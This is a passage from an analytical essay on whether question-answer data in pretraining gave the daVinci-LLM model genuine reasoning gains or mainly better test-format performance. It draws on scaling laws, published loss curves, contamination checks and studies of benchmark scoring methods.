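The result suggests that there was more to learn from the original documents and that additional documents would have helped. However, these models trained on at most one trillion tokens, far fewer than the six trillion at which daVinci-LLM slowed down. Doubts about the plateau also don't explain why QA data worked so well, so one of the other explanations must be at least partly right.

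### How the explanations fit together

Li and colleagues suggest combining these explanations: raw text supplies knowledge and examples of reasoning, and QA data reorganises this material into tasks that resemble tests. They regard the two routes as simplifications that overlap in practice.

Models could get the lightning-distance question wrong for different reasons. One might not have learned to multiply the time by the speed of sound. Another might have learned this but give a number immediately, without calculating it. A third might reach 1,715 metres and then keep writing until the scoring program picks up a different number. Training on the question-answer pair with its steps written out could help all three, and better textbooks might have helped the first. A single model can have each of these problems on different questions. DaVinci-LLM's rise on MATH could therefore have several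 causes, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

In Li and colleagues' second experiment, the gain looks more like a new ability. Their model solved no AIME 2026 problems in 128 attempts. After training on synthetic problems chosen to match its weaknesses, it solved 26.67% of the AIME problems at least once. Better formatting probably doesn't explain all of that gain, although the model could already have had the ability but used it too rarely for it to appear in 128 attempts.

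### What each explanation predicts

The table compares a model trained with QA data to one trained only on raw text. The last column assumes the raw-text model gets fresh or better text and a suitable learning rate.

| Test | New ability | Elicitation | Measurement | Raw text not exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and generative scores | Generative scores rise most on multi-step problems; likelihood scores may also rise | Generative scores rise; likelihood scores change little | Scores rise in the formats that the QA data practises | More raw text raises both |
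| Equal fine-tuning | The QA-trained model stays ahead | The gap closes after few examples | The gap closes once both models have practised the task | The raw-text model is close even before fine-tuning |
| After reinforcement learning | The gap remains or widens | The gap narrows if the raw-text model sometimes succeeds | The gap narrows on tasks like those rewarded | The raw-text model does nearly as well |
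| Benchmarks unlike the training questions | Gains extend to problems with similar reasoning | Gains extend to tasks that raw text prepared the model for | Little or no gain | Raw text also brings gains |
| Larger models | Gains persist, unless larger models can infer the missing steps | Fewer examples are enough | Practice adds a similar number of points until scores near the maximum | Raw text helps for longer, so QA data has a smaller advantage |

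Qin and colleagues consider likelihood scoring closer to a test of what a model knows, so a gain that appears only in generative scores might suggest elicitation. But likelihood scoring leaves no room to write out steps, so it could also miss a newly learned ability to reason in steps. The comparison is therefore more useful for questions of knowledge than of reasoning.

Practice with this format can raise even a likelihood score if the prompt lists the options and the model chooses a letter. For multiple-choice tests of knowledge, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prefer "cloze" scoring, which leaves out the list and compares the probabilities of the full answers.

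Fine-tuning the raw-text and QA-trained models equally can't distinguish elicitation from measurement, because both explanations predict that the gap will close. Benchmarks unlike the training questions separate them better. A thousand fine-tuning examples can teach a model only a limited amount, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 600,000 for mathematics, which might be enough to teach the raw-text model a new ability. So even if the gap closes after that much training, the QA-trained model may have learned something new first. A gap that remains is stronger evidence for a lasting difference in ability.

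A raw-text model that almost never succeeds gives reinforcement learning little to build on, so the gap between it and the QA-trained model could persist after reinforcement learning even if both had the same underlying ability. The length of the worked solutions may also matter. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that adding short solutions to web text in mid-training brought no benefit after reinforcement learning, while adding long ones brought large gains. DaVinci-LLM's largest QA set contains only short solutions, so the gains from that set might not last even if other reasoning data has lasting effects.

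For larger models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provide a formula that makes the disagreement more precise:

score = chance level + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the point at which scores rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, which the researchers believe had more practice with test tasks, and 0 for older models. If practice only adds a fixed number of points, it changes θ. If QA data helps a model learn more from each increase in computation, it should raise α.

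Practice can also lower c. On MMLU, scores first rose above chance at around 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining, but fine-tuning on 64,000 examples lowered this point to about 6 × 10²⁰. Between those two values, practice can take a model from guessing to well above chance, while a larger model would score above chance without it. A large gain at one model size therefore doesn't reliably predict the gain at another.

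## Whether raw text has stopped helping

If daVinci-LLM could still have learned more from raw text, its plateau is evidence about one small model but says little about raw text in general. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether it could have, because a model can keep getting better at predicting text while its scores stay flat. The largest developers' base models improved unusually fast in 2026, but the developers haven't disclosed how much of the training data was raw text.

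### How scores can flatten while loss falls

Loss changes with every small shift in probability, while most benchmarks measure only whether the final answer is right. Suppose a model is asked how far away the lightning is and gives 343 metres a probability of 0.50 and the correct answer, 1,715 metres, a probability of 0.20. After more training, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.30. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 1.61 to 1.20, but a program that grades the model's most probable answer marks it wrong both times.

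Problems with many steps can hide progress for longer, because early improvements in per-step accuracy barely raise the score, while later ones raise it much more. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves about one problem in 1,000. At 60% per step it solves about six in 1,000, and at 90% about 350. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the model never recovers from a mistake.

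Averaging across benchmarks also dilutes progress in any one area. Seven of daVinci-LLM's 19 benchmarks cover science and mathematics, so a two-point rise on all seven would lift the overall average by only 0.7 points. Much of what a model learns from web pages is also irrelevant to the tests. Getting better at predicting news reports and forum posts lowers a model's loss but may not improve its algebra.

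The daVinci-LLM team inferred saturation from benchmark scores, so its model may have kept learning from raw text in ways the tests didn't detect.

### Why a larger model can keep improving

Researchers describe how loss depends on model size and the amount of text with formulas called scaling laws. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, start from a standard one:

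loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each seen once. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. More text shrinks the third term but not the second, which depends only on the model's size.

The group, from Harvard and MIT, fitted the formula to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on up to 30 billion fresh tokens. They got E = 1.35, A = 205, α = 0.283, B = 16,597 and β = 0.435. The table applies these values to a model of daVinci-LLM's size and to one ten times larger. Both models are far outside the range of the experiments, and daVinci-LLM used different text, so the table shows the shape of the curves and doesn't estimate real losses.

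| Raw text | Loss with 3.09 billion parameters | Loss with 30.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 1.873 | 1.670 |
| 6 trillion tokens | 1.819 | 1.616 |
| 8 trillion tokens | 1.813 | 1.611 |
| Unlimited | 1.773 | 1.570 |

For the smaller model, going from six to eight trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.005, a change that could easily be too small to distinguish from noise on a benchmark. Even unlimited text would lower the loss by less than 0.05, whereas making the model ten times larger lowers it by 0.20. After one trillion tokens, the larger model's loss is already below the lowest the smaller one could ever reach. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis call a model like the smaller one "model-bound", because its size limits it more than its data does.

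Under the formula, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount at both model sizes, so the larger model's curve also levels off, but at a lower loss. Its scores could still be rising at that point. In the ten-step example, going from 50% to 60% per step adds half a percentage point to the score, but going from 80% to 90% adds 24 points. The same trillion tokens could therefore leave a small model's MATH score flat and raise a larger model's score noticeably. Training a larger model on daVinci-LLM's raw text beyond six trillion tokens would test this directly, preferably without the low learning rate that may have slowed the original run.

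### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The longest public record of loss at a leading developer comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

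OpenAI measured these losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki chose this test because the company relies on it most to judge its pretraining. The test measures how well a model predicts one company's software, not directly how well it predicts books or solves word problems. OpenAI acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on.

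METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line covers less than a year of releases, so its slope is much less certain than the direction of the change.

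Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its measurements for a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which it introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Failing to correct for this would hide some of the earlier progress and make the ratio of seven too high, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, long after the switch. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the amount of held-out code is small.

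Results from other developers make it less likely that the trend is an artifact of OpenAI's models. Microsoft measured a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using the same code and tokenizer. Anthropic published its own curve in December, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that it also falls over time.

### The pause before the acceleration

OpenAI's record includes a long flat stretch that many people took for a limit at the time. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described press reports that large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessors by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The loss record is consistent with these reports. As Mowshowitz points out, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,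 almost three years apart, and started falling again with GPT-5.3.

A shortage of chips could explain much of the pause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, cites Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, who estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of that year and would have needed around half of them for three months to train GPT-5 at the scale that earlier releases implied. The company also needed those processors to serve users and run experiments. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve models, so there was less reason to pay for a giant pretraining run. GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5.

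The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains METR's chart in a similar way. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If so, the steep decline was partly a catch-up, and extending it for several more years would be a mistake. The flat stretch before it would also have come from OpenAI's scaling problems rather than a limit of text.

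### What the falling loss leaves open

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the work. It doesn't say whether the training data changed. The research could include better filtering, a larger share of code, or synthetic data (text written by a model). A larger share of code would lower the loss on a codebase in particular.

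The falling loss therefore shows that pretraining still works, but not that raw text alone would have been enough. Developers were already using their largest models to make training data in 2024. According to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Understanding AI, Anthropic trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house, partly to generate synthetic data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If OpenAI's 2026 models learned from billions of worked solutions during pretraining, their lower losses wouldn't be evidence against Qin and Liu's view that raw text reaches a limit.

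Scale alone probably doesn't explain the progress at every company. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is less than a tenth of the 10²⁷ that Transformer gives for a GPT-5 that followed the old trend. Better algorithms and better data are the obvious candidates to explain the rest, but the published curves don't show how much each contributed.

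A lower loss doesn't guarantee higher scores. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but IT之家 gives its index score as only 137.

According to a METR note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indices also have not shown the acceleration in loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. A forecaster would have needed the loss to see the change in pretraining and the indices to see most of the progress between GPT-4o and o3.

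### How much better web text has become

Training the same models on older and newer text can show whether text still matters. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, using one public corpus and one public model recipe, which includes the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of recipes and corpora from different years to estimate how much each had contributed to progress.

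The researchers couldn't compare the models by loss, because each corpus favours models trained on similar text. Instead they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, and measured how much less computation the new methods needed to reach the same score as the old ones. At their largest scale, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 corpus cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and improved recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

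Improvements in the recipe and the corpus affected scores mostly independently. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so better text helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

The gains from data seem to come largely from choosing better web pages. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, has about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 corpus, UltraFineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han didn't investigate synthetic data, but neither corpus, as they describe it, relies on question-answer pairs written by a model. They describe only these two corpora in detail, so corpora from the years between may include some synthetic material.

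A classifier that selects web pages to improve benchmark scores may favour quizzes, homework help and explanations, because these resemble the tests. Part of the twelvefold gain could then come from a higher concentration of questions and answers that people wrote. Comparing how often pages with such text occur in the two corpora would help settle this.

The experiment's small scale limits what it implies for daVinci-LLM. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so daVinci-LLM's first six trillion tokens took about 10²³ operations, about 11,000 times as many as the largest runs in this experiment. Those runs' budget of 10¹⁹ operations is enough to train a model with 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, at a common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, even the small 2019 corpus would have been large enough to train on without repetition.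 The experiment therefore mainly measures the effect of the text's quality and provides little evidence about the effect of its quantity.

Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text displaces something more useful, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves fewer documents, which a long training run must repeat many times. They argue a larger corpus of lower average quality can work better in that case.

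Another limitation is that the multiple-choice tests mostly measure knowledge and simple inference, and a model can get better at them without getting better at long calculations. The result is good evidence that the choice of raw text has a large effect on small models, but weaker evidence that better web pages could have restarted daVinci-LLM's progress on competition mathematics.

### Running out of text

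Text can run out before it stops being useful or long after. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They projected that, if trends continued, developers would train on datasets of about that size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they used more text than is efficient for the models' size.

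DaVinci-LLM's six trillion tokens of raw text are about 2% of the central estimate of the world's stock, so a worldwide shortage can't explain its plateau. Its developers had used much of the text they had collected, but they could have collected more. Supply is a more serious concern for the largest models. Patel and Han speak loosely of frontier models training on hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is about the size of the estimated stock. They warn that progress in pretraining could stall if synthetic data is a poor substitute for new text, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

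Repeating text helps for a while. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis extended the scaling law to cover "derived" tokens, which come from repeating or paraphrasing documents that the model already has:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / (D + η · D′)^β

D′ is the number of derived tokens, and η is the value of each one relative to a fresh token, so an η of 1 means a derived token is worth as much as a fresh one. The group found that η falls as D′ grows, so the total benefit approaches a ceiling. Relative to the size of the original corpus, this ceiling is lower for larger models and for models that already have plenty of text.

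By their fitted values, for a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, endless repetition would be worth at most about 48 billion additional fresh tokens, and endless paraphrasing only about nine billion. When they extended the formula to models with seven billion or more parameters, they concluded that paraphrasing would be ineffective.

Some of these paraphrases were a kind of QA data. A small language model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document in one of four styles, which included questions and lists of frequently asked questions. But the group fitted its formula to the loss on ordinary documents. Practice in answering questions might barely improve a model's predictions of the next word on a web page, even if it greatly improved the model's score on a mathematics test. The low ceiling for paraphrases is therefore evidence against using them to replace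 missing text, but it doesn't show how much QA data from a stronger teacher could improve reasoning.

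## Whether the models reason better or only answer in the tested form

Question-answer (QA) data raised daVinci-LLM's scores quickly, but higher scores don't always mean better reasoning. There is strong evidence that practice with a test's format can add many points to a multiple-choice score without adding knowledge. The evidence is weaker for tests such as MATH, where a model has to work through a problem and write its own answer.

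### Giving every model the same practice

In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed fine-tuning all models on the same task-specific data before comparing them, to remove any lead that comes only from practice on the task.

They tried this on 56 base models ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same amount of pretraining computation. The team chose that date because that is when developers' technical reports began to describe practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. To prepare the models for MMLU, the team fine-tuned all of them on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, it fine-tuned them on worked maths problems. When the models were retested, the newer ones' lead had fallen to 0.5 points on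 each test.

To check the method, the team created an advantage they knew came from practice. They fine-tuned copies of the older models. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After the team fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference was 0.6 points on each test.

The fine-tuning may have taught the older models some mathematics as well as the expected form of an answer. But a small amount of training could supply whatever put the newer models ahead. Each model went through 200 million tokens of maths data three times, for a total of 600 million tokens, which is a five-hundredth of the QA data in daVinci-LLM's Stage 2-1.

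Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the method needs a good deal of fine-tuning to compare models fairly, and that suitable data may not exist. If a developer has trained on private task data, outsiders may be unable to correct for it.

### Asking the same question in another form

For multiple-choice tests, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had evidence that didn't depend on fine-tuning. ARC Challenge contains grade-school science questions, and HellaSwag asks how an everyday scene continues. Researchers usually score both with the cloze method, which doesn't list the options. Newer and older models scored within about a point of each other under this method. When the team listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU to the cloze method cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

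Nobody retrained the models between these tests, and the questions were the same, so the newer models' lead must have come mostly from being better at multiple choice. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the lead, because a model that had memorised the answers should do well in both forms.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks individual facts through a model's pretraining and shows that recall can depend on the form of the question. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. It learned to verify statements much later, in a stage of training on long documents. A benchmark score can therefore jump when a model learns the tested form, even if it could already recall the facts in another form.

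### Sudden jumps in ability

On some benchmarks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale, and then they improve rapidly. Researchers call this emergence. Training models on the task makes it happen at a much smaller scale.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning also made scores more predictable. Among the older models, a straight line relating MMLU scores to the logarithm of pretraining computation explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after. Performance on MMLU still improved sharply when measured by the Brier score, which takes a model's probabilities into account, even though some researchers had attributed emergence to all-or-nothing marking.

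*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a similar shift in OpenLLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, fine-tuning on all the available data moved the point of emergence to before the earliest checkpoint in the study.

Progress over time also looks slower when all models have had equal practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much newer models had raised the best score achievable with a given amount of computation. When they fine-tuned every model before testing, the improvement was about one-sixth as large.

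DaVinci-LLM was no longer just guessing when it received its QA data. By six trillion tokens, it had used about ten times the compute at which older models begin to beat chance on MMLU, and it was solving some MATH problems. Its later gains must have come from something other than crossing that threshold, although practice with the test format can also raise the scores of models already past it.

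### Practice without worked solutions

The choice of practice data can change the result of such a comparison. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections in turn. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

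Two rounds of reinforcement learning replaced the worked examples. In the first, the model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected form. In the second, it answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and training rewards the answers that match its most common answer to that question. Apart from the single example, the model is never given a correct answer, so most of the improvement should come from abilities it already had.

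Developers have fine-tuned several versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for reasoning. In published scores, these versions beat their base model by an average of 27.07 points, but the gap nearly vanished once every model had gone through the two rounds. Part of the original gap may reflect differences in testing, because Wang and Heckel took those scores from the papers that introduced the models. They also checked whether the models were merely adapting to particular questions, and found that models that practised on half of MATH-500 did almost as well on the other half.

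DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept a lead after this practice. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that learning from a strong teacher can produce lasting improvements in reasoning. The exception matters for daVinci-LLM because stronger models wrote much of its QA data, though its largest QA set contains only short solutions. All these models received their reasoning data after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't directly test QA data in pretraining.

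### Two ways of scoring MMLU

Qin and colleagues found that changing the scoring method could reverse a ranking. When they scored MMLU by likelihood, OLMo 2 7B was 0.20 points ahead of Qwen2.5 3B. When the models wrote out their answers, Qwen2.5 3B was 2.90 points ahead. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the 0.20-point gap is effectively a tie, while the 2.90-point gap is probably real.

The team attributes the swing to heavier use of QA data in Qwen's pretraining, which would have given the model more practice at turning its knowledge into answers. This is plausible but hard to verify, because Qwen's developers haven't published their data mixture. Writing out an answer also gives a model room to reason, so better reasoning could produce the same swing.

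A similar pattern appears when daVinci-LLM is compared with Olmo 3 7B. DaVinci-LLM scored lower on all five benchmarks that the team scored by likelihood, by an average of 3.7 points. On the 14 benchmarks with written answers, it scored an average of 1.4 points higher. That lead comes from MATH, but without MATH daVinci-LLM would trail by only 0.3 points. The two groups of benchmarks also cover different subjects, so the scoring method may not be the only reason for the difference.

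### When a scoring program misses the answer

Some programs that mark models' written answers look for the final answer only inside a "box", a piece of mathematical formatting that many models use. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning both correctly work out that a runner's average speed is 5 metres per second, which is option B. The base model states this in a sentence, while the trained version puts the letter B in a box. A program that reads only boxes marks only the trained version right.

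Lyu measured the effect on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC Challenge, using four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version of it after reinforcement learning. With programs copied from public code to find the answers, reinforcement learning seemed to add 22.5 points on average. Lyu then used one program that accepted either form of answer for both models, and the gain shrank to 4.0 points. About 82% of the apparent improvement had therefore come from where the models wrote their answers. The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead.

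The effect of format varies greatly between models. In a pair with 32 billion parameters, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, and the base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked. The effect also varies between tests. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both models in a pair boxed almost all their readable answers, so format added almost nothing to the gain measured by programs that look for boxes.

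Lyu studied reinforcement learning, not QA pretraining, so the 82% doesn't carry over to daVinci-LLM. QA data could still change where a model puts its answers. The solved examples in daVinci-LLM's prompts for MATH and GSM8K show the model what an answer should look like, which reduces this risk. But format can matter even on MATH. Lyu cites an experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues in which rewarding a Qwen model for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong, raised its MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers.

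Researchers can make such effects visible by reporting how often a model gives a readable answer. Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *QVAC Genesis III*, did so for small models trained on synthetic science material. They count unreadable answers as wrong, so

accuracy = share of answers that are readable × accuracy on the readable answers

If a model gets half of its readable answers right, raising the readable share from 70% to 99% lifts its accuracy from 35% to almost 50% with no improvement in the answers themselves. One of the team's models, trained on explanations of why each option was right or wrong, gave readable answers 99.45% of the time. Measuring the readable share before and after daVinci-LLM's Stage 2 would show how much of its gain came from more readable answers.

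### The jump on MATH

DaVinci-LLM rose from 22.0 to 62.8 on MATH after training on problems derived partly from MATH itself. If the model had become much better at scientific reasoning in general, it should also score unusually well on tests less connected to its training data. The table compares the finished model with Qwen2.5 3B, which is about the same size, and with Olmo 3 7B. Positive numbers mean daVinci-LLM scored higher.

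| Test | Scoring | Related QA data | Lead over Qwen2.5 3B | Lead over Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | written answer | grown from MATH problems | +25.6 | +23.2 |
| GSM8K | written answer | grown from GSM8K problems | −2.5 | −3.9 |
| GSM-Plus | written answer | grown from GSM8K problems | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro-STEM | written answer | MMLU-style questions | +9.7 | +11.9 |
| MMLU-STEM | likelihood | MMLU-style questions | −8.5 | −6.8 |
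| SuperGPQA | written answer | none modelled on the test | +1.2 | −2.3 |
| GPQA | likelihood | none modelled on the test | +0.9 | −4.7 |

daVinci-LLM's large lead on MATH doesn't extend to GPQA or SuperGPQA, which contain graduate-level questions. Its 0.9-point lead over Qwen2.5 3B on GPQA amounts to only four of the test's 448 questions. Both tests require specialist knowledge, and GPQA's likelihood scoring doesn't let a model write out its working, so a model could improve at multi-step mathematics without doing much better on either. SuperGPQA is the fairer comparison because the models write their answers, but daVinci-LLM is close to the other two models there as well.

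DaVinci-LLM trails on MMLU-STEM, where the team used likelihood scoring, but leads by about ten points on MMLU-Pro-STEM, where it writes out its answers to harder questions. This suggests that its ability to work through problems in writing improved more than its knowledge of science.

Practice with similar problems doesn't explain the whole pattern, since daVinci-LLM trails both models on GSM8K. The other developers may have used more GSM8K-style problems. The Olmo team did train on new problems modelled on MATH, so daVinci-LLM's 23-point lead over Olmo 3 7B is over a model that had practised similar problems.

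GSM-Plus can reveal narrow memorisation because it alters GSM8K problems, in some cases by changing the numbers or adding distracting details. DaVinci-LLM scored 22 points lower on it than on GSM8K. Qwen2.5 3B dropped 24 points and Olmo 3 7B dropped 25, so daVinci-LLM doesn't seem to depend on the original wording more than they do. Altered MATH problems would be more informative, since MATH is where daVinci-LLM's score stands out.

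The table compares finished models and doesn't show how much each score rose in Stage 2. A model could make a large gain on GPQA and still score below another model that started with a higher score.

### Derived questions and leaked questions

A model trained on leaked test questions can recall the answers, but one trained only on problems derived from a benchmark still has to solve new problems of a familiar kind.

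Training data can favour a benchmark's tasks without containing any questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and favours the closest ones. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. DaVinci-LLM's raw text had also gone through some selection of this kind. The makers of its web collection sorted pages into five quality levels by their effect on performance in later tasks.

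Developers decontaminate training data by searching it for leaked test material and removing it. Qin and colleagues mention this step for a collection of mathematical web pages but not for the QA set expanded from GSM8K and MATH. Test material could therefore have leaked into the QA set, but the omission isn't evidence that it did.

Checks on other synthetic datasets have found very little leakage. Vitabile and colleagues searched 159.6 million documents for text that overlapped with their benchmarks and confirmed that 17 of the documents were contaminated. A model had repeated GSM8K and MMLU questions word for word while generating the data. A model can therefore add memorized test questions to a synthetic dataset even if nobody includes them in the source material.

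Word-overlap searches can miss paraphrases. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a stricter check that combines exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a comparison of meaning. It covers 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items, including MATH-500 and GSM8K, or about five million possible pairs. The same check would take far more computation for daVinci-LLM's 138 billion tokens of maths problems. It also would not reduce the effect of practising on similar problems, because a new problem in the style of MATH would pass.

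### Web pages rewritten in other formats

The format of the training text can help on some tests and hurt on others. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. In most runs, half the tokens were ordinary web text and half were web pages that another model had rewritten as maths problems, tables with a question, lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs), or tutorials.

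All four formats gave higher average scores than DCLM, the best collection of ordinary web text in the study, which scored 13.77. Maths problems scored 15.31, tables 14.83, FAQs 14.45 and tutorials 14.30. Scores varied by as much as 0.49 points between repeated runs, so the smallest gain, 0.53 points for tutorials, could be mostly noise.

The averages hide gains and losses on individual tests. With the study's best rewriting model, FAQ text raised the score on ARC by 7.92 points, and tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.72 points. All four formats did worse than web text on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing general data quality with "benchmark-format alignment".

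Practice at choosing answer letters can't explain the gain on ARC, because the team used cloze scoring throughout, which compares how likely the model finds the text of each answer. But ARC consists of questions with answers, as an FAQ does, while HellaSwag tests whether a model can continue a passage, which is closer to training on ordinary web text. Each kind of text seems to help most on tests that resemble it. This could be because the model becomes familiar with the format, or because each kind of text teaches something different.

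Rewritten text could improve results without containing polished reasoning. The best results came from text rewritten by a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and just 68% of a sample of its maths outputs included a complete solution. Another model of the same size wrote tidier text and followed the instructions every time, but its text was less useful for training, apparently because the outputs were too alike. At this small scale, much of the benefit may come from the variety and structure of the text. DaVinci-LLM could still have learned more about reasoning from its much longer training on checked solutions.

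### Why written answers still matter

Answering in the tested form is part of what people want from a model. Someone who asks how far away the lightning was needs to hear 1,715 metres, and a model that has learned the speed of sound but can't produce that answer doesn't help them. Qin and colleagues similarly argue that written answers are the better test for a chatbot, while likelihood scoring is better for a program that ranks options.

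This argument is more convincing for MATH than for multiple choice. A model can raise its score on a four-option test by learning to match answers to letters, which is rarely useful elsewhere. On MATH, it usually has to work through several steps and write the correct result, which it can seldom guess. If QA data teaches a model to write out those steps, it can use the same procedure on new problems. That is a useful improvement even if raw text had already taught the model each step.

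The improvement may still be narrow. DaVinci-LLM stands out most in written mathematics, and its results on GPQA and SuperGPQA show little sign of a comparable advance in other sciences. The 41-point rise on MATH probably reflects a real gain in solving competition problems, plus an unknown number of points from practice and clearer answers.

Other researchers could measure that share, because Qin and colleagues have released the checkpoints. They could fine-tune the six-trillion-token checkpoint on a modest set of worked problems and compare it with the finished model on newly written competition questions. If the older checkpoint caught up, the extra QA data would have added little beyond the practice that a short round of fine-tuning provides.

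## Which ingredient does the work

Four features of daVinci-LLM's question-answer (QA) data could each have raised its scores: the question-and-answer format, the written-out reasoning, the teacher models' knowledge, and the close match with the tests' subjects. The thunder problem has all four. It pairs a question about distance with an answer that shows the calculation, a teacher may have supplied the speed of sound, and a model trained on it will probably do better on tests with similar problems. The daVinci-LLM run introduced all four together and also changed the rest of the mixture, so separating their effects requires other experiments. The best evidence is for written-out reasoning, which helps even without questions, and for the match in subject, which largely determines which scores rise.

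### Reasoning without questions

Several groups have added reasoning to ordinary documents without turning them into questions. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model web pages and told it to simulate an expert's thoughts about them. They placed the thoughts after each page and trained on the result with the usual next-token loss.

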